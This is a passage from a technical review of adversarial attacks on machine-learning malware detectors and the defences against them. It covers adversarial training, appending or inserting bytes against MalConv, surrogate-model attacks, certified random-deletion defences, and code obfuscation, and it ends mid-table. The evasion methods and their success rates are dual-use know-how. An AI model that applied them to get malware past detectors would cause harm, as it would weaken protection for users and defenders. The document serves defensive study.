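Al-Dujaili and colleagues tried four search methods, each with 50 steps. Two of them use relaxation and rounding. They let each entry take any value between 0 and 1, and at each step they raise it by 0.02 if its gradient is positive and lower it by 0.02 if negative. An entry whose gradient stays positive goes from 0 to 1 in 50 steps. This is the iterative attack on images, except that an entry can change by the whole range.

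The result is a vector of fractions. Fixed rounding changes every fraction above a set threshold, such as 0.5, to 1. Random rounding draws a separate threshold between 0 and 1 for each entry, so a fraction of 0.8 becomes 1 with 80% probability. Both methods set the malware's original features back to 1, whatever their fractions.

Suppose that 50 steps turn [1,0,0] into [0.2, 0.8, 0.4]. Feature 1 has fallen because its presence is evidence of malware, but the malware needs it, so it goes back to 1. Fixed rounding at 0.5 adds feature 2, leaves out feature 3, and always arrives at [1,1,0]. The network in the example still calls that vector malware. Random rounding can arrive at any member of the set:

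| Vector | Fixed rounding | Random rounding |
|---|---|---|
| [1,0,0] | never | 12% |
| [1,1,0] | always | 48% |
| [1,0,1] | never | 8% |
| [1,1,1] | never | 32% |

Random rounding therefore has about a one-in-three chance of finding the one version that the network labels benign. Both methods finally compare the rounded vector with the original and keep the one with the higher loss.

The other two methods use only vectors of 0s and 1s. One can set several bits at once, adding every absent feature whose gradient entry is at least the root mean square of all the entries. If the gradient at [1,0,0] is (−0.1, 0.3, 0.25), the root mean square is about 0.23, so the method adds features 2 and 3 together. The other sets one bit at a time and would add only feature 2 in its first step. Both methods can undo an earlier addition, and both keep the highest-loss vector they have visited.

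None of the methods has an edit budget like the Android study's. The method that sets one bit at a time can add at most 50 imports in 50 steps, but the other three can add any number. The evasion rates below are therefore for an attacker with far more freedom than one limited to 20 additions.

### Which attacks each network resisted

Al-Dujaili and colleagues trained one network in the ordinary way, one with each of their four methods, and one with the greedy method of Grosse and colleagues. They then tried all five attacks on all six networks. The table gives the percentage of the 3,800 malicious test files that evaded detection, counting files that the network missed before any edits.

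| Training | No edits | Fixed rounding | Random rounding | Several bits | One bit | Grosse method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.1 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 41.7 | 99.7 |
| Fixed rounding | 6.4 | 6.4 | 21.1 | 7.3 | 27.4 | 99.2 |
| Random rounding | 5.7 | 7.0 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 6.8 | 35.0 |
| Several bits | 7.6 | 39.6 | 17.8 | 7.6 | 10.9 | 68.4 |
| One bit | 7.6 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 91.8 | 7.9 | 98.6 |
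| Grosse method | 14.0 | 69.3 | 69.3 | 37.5 | 14.1 | 15.6 |

Four of the five attacks evaded the ordinary network almost every time. Training with random rounding reduced the evasion rates of the study's own attacks to between 5.9% and 7.0%, slightly above the 5.7% of malware that this network missed without any attack. The Grosse method still evaded it 35.0% of the time.

Every network did well against the attack it had trained on, but that is poor evidence of robustness. The clearest case is the network trained with fixed rounding. The attack it had trained on evaded it no more often than unaltered malware did, while the Grosse method evaded it 99.2% of the time.

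The 41.7% for setting one bit at a time looks odd beside the 99.7% for the Grosse method, which also adds one feature per step. The choice of gradient can't explain the difference. Because the two class probabilities add up to 1, ranking features by how fast they raise the loss gives the same order as ranking them by how fast they raise the benign probability.

A more likely cause is a flaw in the search. As the paper defines it, the one-bit method ranks all features, including those the malware already has, by how much changing them would raise the loss. If the top-ranked change is to remove an original import, the method removes it and the additive rule immediately restores it. The vector is then unchanged, so the next step repeats the removal and the search is stuck. The Grosse method considers only absent features, so it does not get stuck this way. Al-Dujaili and colleagues do not discuss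 the gap, but their training results fit this explanation, since the network trained on one-bit attacks was about as easy to evade as the ordinary one.

### False alarms and coverage

The ordinary network flagged 8.2% of benign test files. Training with random rounding raised this by 3.6 percentage points to 11.8%, or about 137 more false alarms among 3,800 benign files. It also reduced the share of malware missed by 2.4 points. Because half the test files are malware, these changes nearly cancel out, and overall accuracy fell from 91.9% to 91.3%. Almost all files on a real computer are benign, so the extra false alarms would outnumber the extra malware caught.

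Al-Dujaili and colleagues attribute the increase to the fact that altered malware can resemble benign programs, so a network that learns to flag altered malware will also flag some benign programs. The false alarms also complicate the comparison between networks, because a detector that flags more files of every kind is harder to evade. Testing every network at the same false-alarm rate would have shown how much of the resistance to evasion came from flagging more files. False alarms instead fell to 4.3% for the network trained with the Grosse method, which missed 14.0% of malware.

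They also proposed a way to judge robustness during training, without running any attacks afterwards. Their coverage measure is the number of altered versions that a method generates for a malicious program, divided by the number of members in the program's additive set, and averaged over programs. The denominator makes the exact value practically zero for any method. What they report instead is an estimate of how many distinct malware vectors the network saw in training for each original one:

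| Training | Distinct vectors per original | Mean evasion rate over the five attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Random rounding | 4.0 | 12.1% |
| Several bits | 3.5 | 28.9% |
| Fixed rounding | 2.6 | 32.3% |
| Grosse method | 1.6 | 41.2% |
| One bit | 1.0 | 79.5% |
| Ordinary | 1.0 | 88.1% |

The mean evasion rates, calculated here from the study's results, fall steadily as coverage rises. The one-bit method's coverage was 1.0, so it apparently produced hardly any new vectors in 150 passes through the data, which is further evidence that its search was stuck.

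Six networks, each trained once, are too few to show that coverage causes robustness. The training methods also differ in how damaging their altered versions are, and either difference could produce this pattern. A method that added imports at random would score very high on coverage, but a network would probably learn little from it, since random additions had little effect on the DREBIN network in Podschwadt and Takabi's experiment. Al-Dujaili and colleagues acknowledge that their measure ignores where the new vectors lie in relation to benign programs. Higher coverage also doesn't match greater robustness when each network faces the attack that works best against it. The network trained with the Grosse method had lower coverage than the fixed-rounding network, yet it was evaded only 69.3% of the time, compared with 99.2%. Testing whether coverage causes robustness would require varying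 the number of versions while keeping the search method the same.

### Stronger attacks on the same defence

Random rounding became a standard defence for later studies to test. *A Framework for Enhancing Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) applied min-max training to DREBIN apps. The training helped considerably against attackers with partial knowledge, but not against three of the full-knowledge attacks, including the Grosse method and setting one bit at a time. The one-bit attack was therefore among the strongest in this study, which again suggests that its poor results in 2018 came from how the search was set up.

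Li and colleagues combined adversarial training with several other defences and won a 2019 competition in which they knew neither the attacks nor the names of the features. On DREBIN, the combined defence's accuracy on altered malware averaged 98.5% against attackers with partial knowledge and 89.1% against those with full knowledge, but it was 76.0% in the competition. They conclude that defenders need to know as much as possible about the attack. The competition also used different data, so the drop can't be attributed entirely to missing knowledge.

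Jafari and Shameli-Sendi trained a network with random rounding on Android apps and attacked it with a search designed for yes-or-no features. Such a search needs to keep the number of changes small, but a count has no useful gradient. They replaced it with a smooth approximation,

Σ δⱼ² / (δⱼ² + σ),

where δⱼ is the change to entry j and σ is a small positive number. An unchanged entry adds 0 to the sum and a full change adds almost 1, so the total is close to the number of changed features, and the attacker can follow its gradient.

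On 3,104 malicious apps, this attack evaded the adversarially trained network 51% of the time with up to 10 changes, 92% with up to 50, and 99% with no limit. Adversarial training raised the median number of changes needed from 4 to 10, but the false alarm rate rose from 3.1% to 6.5%. The attack could remove features as well as add them, so its evasion rates are not directly comparable with those for Windows imports.

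The rounding method alone made a large difference, as it had with the undefended network. The same image attack evaded the hardened network 26% of the time with the better of the two usual rounding methods, but 68% when Jafari and Shameli-Sendi applied the largest changes first. Another defence combines adversarial training with a second model that screens for suspicious inputs. Fifteen earlier attacks had each evaded this defence less than 17% of the time, but the new attack evaded it 95% of the time when the number of changes was unlimited.

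Other comparisons report mixed results. Rashid and Such (2022), in *StratDef*, tested existing defences on Windows and Android malware and found that only a few adversarially trained models were substantially better than undefended ones. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) found that adding correctly labelled altered malware to the training data consistently brought evasion below the baseline on both of its Windows datasets, although many of its altered samples could evade only the weaker detectors.

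### Borrowing gradients from a copy

All these attacks need a gradient, which some detectors do not have. A random forest, for example, combines the votes of many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features, so a tiny change to an entry usually leaves the answer unchanged, and the gradient is zero. In *Learning to Look Benign*, Dautartas, Kurasova and colleagues (2026) attacked a detector of this kind by training a neural network to imitate it.

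Their detector combines two random forests with two logistic regressions, and sorts Windows programs into malware and five kinds of benign software, such as office tools and multimedia programs. It represents each program as a vector of 2,713 imports. The copy was trained by distillation, learning mainly from the detector's probabilities for each training program and less from the true labels. It classified 84.6% of test programs correctly, compared with 85.3% for the detector. The copy provides gradients, which the detector lacks. The 2016 defence also used distillation, but in a way that could hide a network's gradients.

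The attack itself uses a second neural network, a generator, which takes a malware vector x and a benign category and gives each import j a score sⱼ between 0 and 1. The altered entry is

x̃ⱼ = xⱼ + (1 − xⱼ)sⱼ.

If the malware already has the import, the second term is zero and the entry stays at 1. Otherwise the entry equals the score. After training, the attacker adds the k absent imports with the highest scores.

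During training, the generator rounds its scores before passing the vector to the copy, because the copy was trained only on 0s and 1s. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so the generator would learn nothing through it. Dautartas and colleagues use a common workaround, the straight-through estimator. A score of 0.7 is rounded to 1 before the copy classifies the vector, but the gradient passes back through the rounding step unchanged and is used to adjust the 0.7. This gradient is mathematically wrong but often good enough to learn from. SLEIPNIR's rounding methods instead follow correct gradients at fractional vectors, which no program has, and round only at the end.

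A separate classifier picks the benign category that each malicious program already resembles most. The generator also learns to favour imports found in real programs of that category and to give high scores to only a few imports. When the attack with 20 additions succeeded, the detector assigned the program to the chosen category 99% of the time.

Dautartas and colleagues compared the generator with two simpler ways to choose imports. One picks the imports most common in the chosen benign category, and the other picks at random. The table shows the percentage of malware that the detector still caught, averaged over 20 repetitions.

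| Imports added | Generator | Most frequent | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.5 | 87.5 | 87.5 |
| 5 | 75.0 | 83.7 | 87.2 |
| 10 | 58.8 | 77.4 | 87.1 |
| 20 | 30.0 | 69.0 | 87.2 |
| 50 | 5.4 | 49.5 | 85.3 |

Random additions had almost no effect, so the choice of imports matters more than their number. The frequency method is a weaker comparison than it looks. According to the paper, it selects the same imports for a category regardless of what the malware already contains, so it may use some of its allowed additions on imports that are already there. An import can also be frequent in benign software because nearly every program has it, in which case its presence does not suggest that a program is benign. A greedy search on the copy's gradients would have been a stronger baseline. Without one, it is unclear how much the generator improves on using the copy alone.

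The dataset has only 3,799 programs, 678 of them malicious. Each test set held 15% of the data, including about 100 malicious programs, so one malicious program changes a result by about a percentage point. With 20 additions, the generator's results averaged 30%, but the attack worked much better in some runs than in others. The standard deviation across repetitions was 18 points, compared with 5 for each of the other methods. The benign files came from installed applications, often several from one installation, so a random split can put related files in both the training and the test data. That would make benign categories easier to recognise than they would be among unfamiliar software.

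The attacker also has more access than the term "grey-box" implies. Dautartas and colleagues assume that the attacker has the training data but not the detector's internal parameters. But training the copy also requires the detector's full probabilities for every training program, and they tuned the generator by measuring how well it fooled the detector itself.

Dautartas and colleagues also rebuilt ten malicious files with 50 added imports each and submitted them to VirusTotal. On average, the number of engines that flagged a file fell from 48.7 to 22.3, out of about 71. Part of the drop may have had other causes, because rebuilding a file changes more than its list of imports and they did not use files rebuilt with random imports as a control. They recommend adversarial training as a defence but did not test it.

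### Hardening with a learned attacker

The most extensive recent test of adversarial training is on Android. *REPLICANT*, from August 2026, trains an attacker by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from rewards which ones to choose. Each action transplants a code fragment from a benign app into malware, adding a known set of features and removing none. The trained attacker applies what it has learned to each new malicious app instead of starting a new search.

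Used as an attack with access only to the detector's labels, it evaded detection for an average of 78.8% of malicious apps within 20 queries, across 1,764 combinations of practice and target detectors. The best earlier Android attack in the comparison reached 65.2%. In the training experiments, the attacker had full knowledge of the detector and received a reward whenever an edit lowered the malware score.

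The hardening took 15 rounds. In each round, the researchers trained a new attacker against the current detector and added every distinct evasive variant it found during training to the detector's training data. Attackers found fewer variants as the detector improved. In one experiment, where attackers got the same amount of training in every round, they found about 15,800 variants in the first round and 82 in the last. The researchers therefore doubled the attacker's training every five rounds.

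They hardened seven kinds of detector in this way, and also with the greedy attack of Pierazzi and colleagues, which picks code fragments by their contribution to the detector's decision. They then tested both attacks against each hardened detector. The evasion rates are averages over the seven detectors and count only malware that every detector had caught before the edits.

| Hardened against | Evaded by the learned attacker | Evaded by the greedy attacker |
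|---|---|---|
| Learned attacker | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| Greedy attacker | 62.4% | 35.6% |

Training against the learned attacker worked better in both columns, even against the greedy attack, which those detectors had not been trained on. *REPLICANT* attributes this to diversity, because the greedy attack keeps reusing the same few fragments, whereas the learned attacker tries many combinations while it is still learning. This resembles the coverage argument of Al-Dujaili and colleagues and has the same weakness. The learned attacker is also the stronger of the two, so its strength could explain the result instead.

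The averages hide large differences between detectors. For Grosse and colleagues' neural network, the two kinds of hardening gave similar results, with evasion rates between 7% and 17%. The original linear DREBIN detector gained nothing from training against the greedy attack, which still evaded it every time, but training against the learned attacker reduced both evasion rates to about 10%. The greedy attack still evaded one network that groups similar malware together 51% of the time, even after that network had been hardened against the learned attacker.

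Hardening also made the detectors worse at ordinary malware detection. In the first month after training, it lowered their average F1 score, which combines missed malware and false alarms into one number up to 100, from 80.4 to 74.8. The score of a linear detector with capped weights fell from 78.7 to 60.8. Over three years, the hardened detectors averaged slightly higher than the originals, 29.5 against 26.7, but both scores are poor because apps had changed so much.

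The protection depended heavily on the defender knowing which edits the attacker could make. In a further experiment, the detectors were trained against only half of the code fragments. An attacker limited to that half evaded them 8.7% of the time, but the rate rose to 91.3% when the attacker could also use the other half. The attacker's method was otherwise unchanged, and every edit was still an addition. A detector of the kind that Herzog and colleagues propose would not depend on which additions the defender had anticipated, because its score cannot fall when features are added.

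*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) found a similar gap between kinds of edit. It trained detectors to resist either small changes spread across an entire input or sparse changes to the program that keep its structure. Training on the sparse changes gave no protection against the small ones, and training on the small changes did not consistently protect against the sparse ones.

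Detectors also need regular updates as software changes, and an update can undo the hardening. When *REPLICANT* updated hardened detectors with 400 newly labelled apps a month, the average F1 score over three years rose from 29.5 to 47.9, but the evasion rate rose from 0.1% to 19.4%. Adding a round of adversarial training to each update gave an F1 score of 49.0 and an evasion rate of 0.6%. The attackers in this experiment were fixed at the start, so they didn't learn from the updated detectors. Before any updates, they evaded the hardened detectors only 0.1% of the time, compared with 9.9% in the main experiment, so an attacker who keeps learning would probably succeed much more often than 0.6% of the time.

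## Detectors that read raw bytes, and the limits of adding unused content

Imports and declared permissions are a small part of a program file. A detector that reads every byte, such as MalConv, also reads the program's code, text and icons, and any data the program never uses. Attackers can add unused data with any byte values without disturbing the rest of the program. This gives them far more freedom than a list of imports does, but how much it helps them evade detection depends on where in the file they put the data.

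### How MalConv turns bytes into a score

MalConv ignores the numerical order of byte values because a higher value doesn't mean more of anything. In text, for example, byte 65 is the letter A and byte 66 is the letter B. MalConv learns a vector of eight numbers, called an embedding, for each value. Two values can end up with similar vectors if treating them alike helps the network detect malware. A 257th symbol fills the empty positions after the end of a short file.

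MalConv then divides the file into non-overlapping windows of 500 bytes. Each of its 128 filters scores every window by how well it matches a pattern the filter has learned. Max-pooling keeps only the highest score from each filter, and the last layers turn these 128 scores into a probability that the file is malware. A file at the two-megabyte limit has about 4,195 windows, but at most 128 of them can affect the result.

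Raff and colleagues chose this design because the parts of a Windows program can appear in almost any order, so a pattern should count wherever it occurs. They preferred the maximum to the average because an informative pattern may occur only once, and averaging over a large file would dilute it. Both reasons make sense for ordinary malware, but the design also counts patterns that an attacker puts in data the program never uses.

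Suppose a filter's responses to the three windows of a short file are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4. Max-pooling keeps the largest, 0.9. Adding a window with a response of 0.7 changes nothing, while adding one with a response of 1.3 raises the filter's value to 1.3. Apart from the effect of replacing empty positions, appending whole windows can raise a filter's value but never lower it. An attacker can still lower the malware score by raising the values of filters that respond to patterns typical of benign software. This does not work against detectors whose score cannot fall when features are added.

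### Between two valid bytes

A gradient step on an embedding rarely ends at a valid byte. *Adversarial EXEmples* (Demetrio, Coull and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with an embedding that represents each byte by two numbers instead of eight. Byte 0 lies at (1, 2) and byte 1 at (1, 5). A gradient step moves byte 0 to (1, 4.5), which doesn't correspond to any byte. The attacker therefore has to write the nearest valid byte, byte 1, into the file.

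Replacing the new point with the nearest valid one can undo the gain. Suppose that the network labels a file malware at a score of 0.5 or more, and that a step from the original byte at (1, 2) to (1, 4.5) lowers the score from 0.60 to 0.48. The nearest valid point is the byte at (1, 5), where the score is 0.52, so the network still detects the file. A shorter step that ends at (1, 3) leaves the byte unchanged, because the nearest valid point is the starting one.

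Rounding causes a similar loss for binary features, where each entry has only two possible values. With raw bytes, the attacker must choose among 256 points in eight dimensions, and the nearest one may lie well off the direction the gradient indicates.

Kolosnjaji, Demontis and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Malware Binaries*, use a different rule to choose the byte. They draw a line from the current point in the direction in which the malware score falls fastest, then choose the byte closest to the line among those that lie forwards along it. This always gives a valid byte that differs from the current one. But the chosen byte may be too far from the current point for the gradient to predict the score reliably, so the score can still rise.

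### Ten thousand bytes at the end

Kolosnjaji and colleagues used this rule to test the simplest edit, adding bytes only at the end of a file. They trained their own version of MalConv, with an input limit of one million bytes, on half of a collection of 9,195 malicious and 4,000 benign files. They attacked 200 malicious files from the other half, adding up to 10,000 bytes to each and revising every added byte up to 20 times. With the full 10,000 bytes, an average of 60% of the files evaded the network across three random splits of the data, while adding random bytes had little effect.

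The 60% may include malware that the network missed even before editing. The network detected only 84.7% of malware on average, and the paper does not mention excluding the missed files from the 200. A later study cites success rates of up to 15% for the random additions in this experiment. The network missed about the same share of unedited malware, so the random bytes may have had no effect.

Kolosnjaji and colleagues describe the additions as less than 1% of the bytes the network reads, a percentage based on its million-byte input, most of which is empty for a typical file. The average malware file in the sample had 339,803 bytes, so adding 10,000 bytes made it about 3% longer.

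They also found that gradients were much larger near the start of a file than near the end. Files differ in length, so late positions are often empty and carry less information for the network. They expected edits near the start to be more effective, but harder to make without breaking the program.

### How the training data changed the result

Suciu, Coull and Johns (2018), in *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection*, asked whether such results would hold for networks trained on more data. They compared three versions of MalConv. The first was trained on about 8,600 files, roughly as many as in the earlier study; the second on 900,000 files from EMBER, a public collection of data on Windows programs; and the third on 12.5 million files.

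They attacked 400 malware files that the network had detected before any edits. Their main attack changed all the added bytes in a single gradient step, then mapped each result to the nearest valid byte. They also tried adding random bytes and content copied from benign programs. The table shows the share of files that evaded each network with 10,000 bytes added at the end.

| Training files | Random bytes | Benign content | One gradient step |
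|---|---|---|---|
| About 8,600 | 0% | 9% | 1% |
| 900,000 | 0% | 2% | 33% |
| 12.5 million | 0% | 1% | 71% |

The network with the most training data was the easiest to evade with the gradient attack. Suciu and colleagues suggest that it had learned more about sequences of bytes, so a single gradient gave the attacker more useful information. The smallest network was a much worse detector, with 73% accuracy on a test set where the largest reached 89%. Its resistance to the attack is weak evidence of robustness, because one gradient step is a crude search and adding benign content worked against this network more often than against the others.

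Suciu and colleagues also tried to reproduce the attack of Kolosnjaji and colleagues, but none of their altered files evaded detection. They noticed that some added bytes kept cycling through the same values instead of settling. To fill the empty positions after a file, Kolosnjaji and colleagues used byte 0, which also occurs in real programs, while Suciu and colleagues used the special symbol. Neither possible cause was tested separately, so the reason for the failure remains open.

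An attacker also needs to know the particular network. One network was trained on EMBER and another on 12.5 million files. In each experiment, at most two of the files that evaded one of these networks also evaded the other.

### Why position matters

Bytes added at the end of a file have to fit within the network's input limit. Suciu and colleagues found that 13% of the 200 malware files they examined were already longer than MalConv's limit, so the network would never read anything added at the end. Where there is room, the added bytes must produce strong filter responses on their own, which usually means filling a whole 500-byte window.

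Bytes inside the file can share a window with existing content. Compilers leave unused gaps between the parts of a program, and Suciu and colleagues tested changing the bytes in these gaps. Against the network trained on 12.5 million files, changing about 1,000 bytes in the gaps let 27% of files evade detection, while the same number at the end of the file let about 20% evade it. Against the EMBER network, 291 bytes in the gaps worked about as well as 500 at the end.

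The gaps are small, however, and provide only about 2,000 usable bytes per file on average. This attack achieved at most 15% against the EMBER network and 28% against the other, well below the 33% and 71% achieved with 10,000 bytes appended to the end of the file. Each byte had more effect inside the file, but the attacker could change far fewer of them.

Demetrio and colleagues compared more kinds of edit on 104 malware files. They attacked a MalConv network with a one-megabyte input limit and several versions of a deeper network that reads only the first 100 kilobytes. The deeper network passes the file through five layers of filters, which preserves information about where patterns occur. They also attacked a decision-tree detector that uses 2,381 expert-designed features, such as imports, counts of byte values and properties of the header, which describes how the file is organised. Each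 detector used a threshold meant to flag 0.1% of benign files. The table summarises their findings.

| Edit | MalConv | Deeper network | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised bytes at the end | Effective, with about 10 KB | Little effect | Little effect |
| Changes to 58 unused header bytes | Effective | Little effect | Little effect |
| Changes to all unused bytes in that part of the header | Effective | Effective | Little effect |
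| New space in the header | Effective | Effective | Little effect |
| New space before the program's main content | Effective only without gradients | Effective | Little effect |
| Benign content at the end | Effective | Little effect | Effective |

Bytes added to the end of a file had little effect on the deeper network because its input limit cut most of them off. Eljamal and Hendawi's transformer reads only the first 50,000 bytes of a file, so it would also ignore anything added to the end of a longer program. But a short limit is a poor defence because the detector also misses any malicious content beyond it.

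Inserting new space near the start of the file worked much better, and required additions of only about 2% of the deeper network's input. Demetrio and colleagues suggest that the network had learned patterns tied to particular positions, and that the edit moved them. Adding an import leaves every original item on a checklist of features unchanged, but inserting one byte near the start of a file shifts every later byte by one position. Only an addition at the end leaves the original byte sequence in place.

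Another reason MalConv was sensitive to small changes in the header is that about 60% of the windows that influenced its output came from there, in Raff and colleagues' analysis of 224 programs. They saw this as progress, because an earlier kind of byte-based detector had taken almost all its information from the header. *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2019) argued that MalConv nevertheless focuses on the wrong sequences of bytes. The effect of changing only 58 unused bytes supports this criticism, since those bytes don't influence what a modern program does.

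When the attack added new space before the main content, a failed search again looked like robustness. The gradient attack made little progress against MalConv because the gradients at the added positions were mostly zero. Max-pooling can explain this, since a small change to a window leaves the output exactly the same if that window does not have the highest response for any filter. Demetrio and colleagues then used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and varies the most successful attempts and needs only the detector's scores. With 3,000 queries per file, it evaded MalConv using the same kind of edit.

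The decision trees resisted all the optimised bytes, but not content copied from benign programs. Byte patterns are only a small part of the trees' input, and benign content can also change other features, such as those based on readable text. However, the sample had only 104 files, and 37 of them also appear in the EMBER collection, which supplied the training data for several of the detectors.

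### Results from 2026

Decision trees with these features are much easier to evade when the attacker can combine several kinds of edit. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (May 2026) ran five attack programs in six configurations on two large collections of Windows malware. The attacks could add content, change header fields and, in some cases, compress or encrypt the original program. For each file, the researchers kept the altered version with the lowest malware score from EMBER's decision trees, preferring versions that had not grown too much.

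In one collection, the trees detected 18,750 files before any edits, and 98.35% of those files evaded them after the edits. In the other, they detected 25,204 files, of which 92.20% then evaded them. These rates exclude malware that the trees had already missed, which was more than half of the first collection and about a quarter of the second.

The rates are for the best of several attempts against a detector from 2018. A newer version, EMBER2024, detected 97.6% of the first collection before any edits, and the attack programs that targeted it had a fairly low success rate. Most leading antivirus products also resisted the altered files well, and attacks designed for EMBER's trees, in particular, did not transfer well to them.

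The researchers did not check that the altered files still worked. They relied on the attack programs to preserve functionality, but acknowledge that such programs sometimes produce faulty files. One attack program returned the same output for many different inputs, and the researchers filtered out these cases. The reported rates are therefore an upper limit on the share of files that evade detection and still run.

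Adding content can also make files conspicuously large. The attack program that copied whole sections from benign software was among the most effective, but in one collection it increased file size by more than 1,000% on average.

Experiments with the dataset also show that adversarial training depends on correct labels. The researchers trained a new detector on the first collection, and 26.1% of the altered malware evaded it. When they replaced 0.5% of the training data with altered malware labelled benign, the evasion rate rose to 92.8%. The detector's F1 score on ordinary files stayed at 0.996, so a standard test would not have revealed the problem.

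### A guarantee from random deletion

All these evasion rates depend on how well the attacker searched. A certificate instead proves that no edit within a stated limit can change the detector's classification. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) obtained such certificates for MalConv by deleting bytes at random.

Huang and colleagues' detector makes many copies of a file and deletes each byte of each copy with a fixed probability p. MalConv classifies each shortened copy, and the detector labels the file malware if at least half of the copies are classified as malicious. The shortened copies don't need to run, because they are only input to MalConv. Huang and colleagues also trained MalConv on shortened files, since networks trained only on complete files usually perform badly on them.

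Suppose that the share of copies classified as malware is μ, and that an attacker then inserts n bytes into the file. In any one copy, the chance that all n inserted bytes disappear is pⁿ. When they do, what remains is the same as a random shortened copy of the original, so MalConv calls it malware with probability μ. The share for the altered file is therefore at least

pⁿ × μ,

whatever the inserted bytes are and wherever they go. As long as this is at least one half, the file is still labelled malware.

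If p = 0.995 and μ = 0.95, the share after 100 insertions is at least 0.606 × 0.95 = 0.575. This lower bound is still just above 0.5 after 128 insertions but falls below it after 129, so the certificate covers up to 128 inserted bytes. The label may stay the same after the 129th, but the proof no longer guarantees it.

Huang and colleagues also certify against attackers who can delete and replace bytes. The edit distance between two files is the smallest number of single-byte insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. After r edits of any kind, the share of malware votes is at least μ − 1 + pʳ. With the same numbers as before, this guarantees that the label stays the same for up to 119 edits.

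The guarantee holds even against an attacker with full knowledge of the detector and unlimited computing power. It also covers altered files that would no longer run, so it is stricter than defending against real attacks requires. But the detector can only estimate μ from a sample of copies, so each certificate holds with a chosen high probability, not with certainty. Certifying a file also takes thousands of runs of MalConv.

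Deleting more bytes gives larger certificates but eventually lowers accuracy. The table shows results on a dataset that Huang and colleagues compiled the same way Al-Dujaili and colleagues compiled theirs.

| Bytes deleted | Accuracy | Median number of edits certified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | None |
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 |
| 97% | 97.4% | 22 |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 |

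MalConv could still classify most files correctly with 99.5% of their bytes deleted. Accuracy fell much more on a second dataset, drawn from VirusTotal, where deleting 99% of the bytes lowered it from 98.9% to 86.9% for the same median certificate of 68 edits.

A better network would hardly enlarge these certificates. With 99.5% of the bytes deleted, the method could certify at most 138 edits even if every copy of a file received the same label, and the median was already 137. Defenders can gain more by requiring fewer votes to label a file malware, which makes it harder to turn a malware label into a benign one. Huang and colleagues raised the median for malware to as many as 582 edits this way without losing accuracy.

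The median of 137 edits, about 0.06% of a file's length, is still far below the 10,000 bytes that the attacks added at the end of a file. With a threshold of one half, certifying 10,000 insertions would require deleting all but about one byte in 14,000. That would leave about 24 bytes of a file of average length in Kolosnjaji and colleagues' sample.

A detector may resist attacks that its certificate doesn't cover, but the evidence for random deletion is mixed. Huang and colleagues tested six published attacks with no limit on the number of edits, and their detector had the lowest evasion rate against four of them. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) reports a less favourable test, in which a genetic algorithm chose 10,000 bytes at the end of files and in the gaps inside them. Detection fell from 97.8% to 73.8%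 for the random-deletion version of MalConv, but only from 94.2% to 85.0% for the ordinary version.

The same study found that voting over separate chunks of a file worked much better. Detection fell only from 96.8% to 95.8%, and the certificates guaranteed a rate of 95.4%. An added block affects only a few chunks, so it can change only a few votes. This protection suits additions in one place, but Huang and colleagues object that many published attacks aren't confined to a single block. Their own certificate covers edits scattered throughout a file.

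### Newer certificates

Random deletion uses the same rate for every file, although long files can usually tolerate losing a larger share of their contents than short ones. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) increases the rate with file length. Its basic form keeps roughly the same number of items from every long file. Varying the rate required a new proof, because an attacker who adds material to a file also changes its deletion rate.

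Compared with earlier methods, *AdaptDel* increased the average number of certified edits by more than 50% and lost at most two percentage points of accuracy. The experiments used only text, such as reviews and emails. The method might also help with program files, which vary greatly in length too, but shortening a program may remove the details needed to classify it sooner than shortening a review does.

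*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) randomly deletes features instead of bytes. It uses the 2,381 features that EMBER's trees use and divides them into groups of about 50. The detector makes 50 copies of a file's feature vector, and in each copy it sets a random fifth of the groups to zero and adds noise to some of the remaining features. It then classifies the copies and takes a vote. This requires much less computation than running MalConv thousands of times, and it works with decision trees.

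Their certificate limits how far the feature vector can change, which is harder to relate to an attacker's actions than a limit in bytes. Inserting one block can alter a file's size, byte counts and text statistics, so a small edit to the program may change the vector a lot. A certificate in bytes avoids this problem, but so far it covers far fewer bytes than attackers can easily add.

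## Source-code obfuscation as an optimisation problem

Adding unused bytes to a file leaves the original program untouched. Someone who has the source code can also change the program's text without changing what it does, because much of that text, such as variable names, is there only to help human readers. Developers have long used obfuscation to deter reverse engineering. In 2021 Srikant and colleagues treated obfuscation as an optimisation problem, in which an attacker looks for the few edits that most mislead a neural network while preserving the program's behaviour.

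Their network takes functions from harmless Python and Java programs, with each function's name removed, and predicts the name. A function's name usually indicates what the function does, so the task tests whether a network can summarise code rather than detect malware.

### Where to edit and what to write

Earlier attacks on models of code searched for misleading words to insert into a program but had no systematic way to choose where to insert them. Zhang and colleagues (2020) searched for variable names by random sampling. Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019) used gradients instead, and also inserted print statements. Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020) allowed more kinds of edit but picked both the kind and the location at random. As a defence, Bielik and Vechev (2020) trained a model to abstain when it was unsure whether someone had altered the program.

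Srikant and colleagues call each place where an edit is possible a site. They optimise both site selection, which chooses up to k sites to edit, and site perturbation, which chooses what to write at each of them.

They allow six kinds of edit, each either a replacement or an insertion. A typical replacement renames a local variable. A typical insertion adds a print statement, which leaves the surrounding code unchanged but adds to the program's output. Only insertions are additive. If a detector has a feature for a certain name, renaming changes that feature from 1 to 0, which the additive rule forbids.

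Their example is a function with two lines:

```
def foo():
    b = 0
    r = b + 5
```

It has five sites: the names b and r, and three places for a new statement (before, between and after the two lines). The 12 tokens mentioned earlier are nine pieces of code and these three empty places. In the table, P is the original program, z marks the positions to edit, and P′ is the result.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
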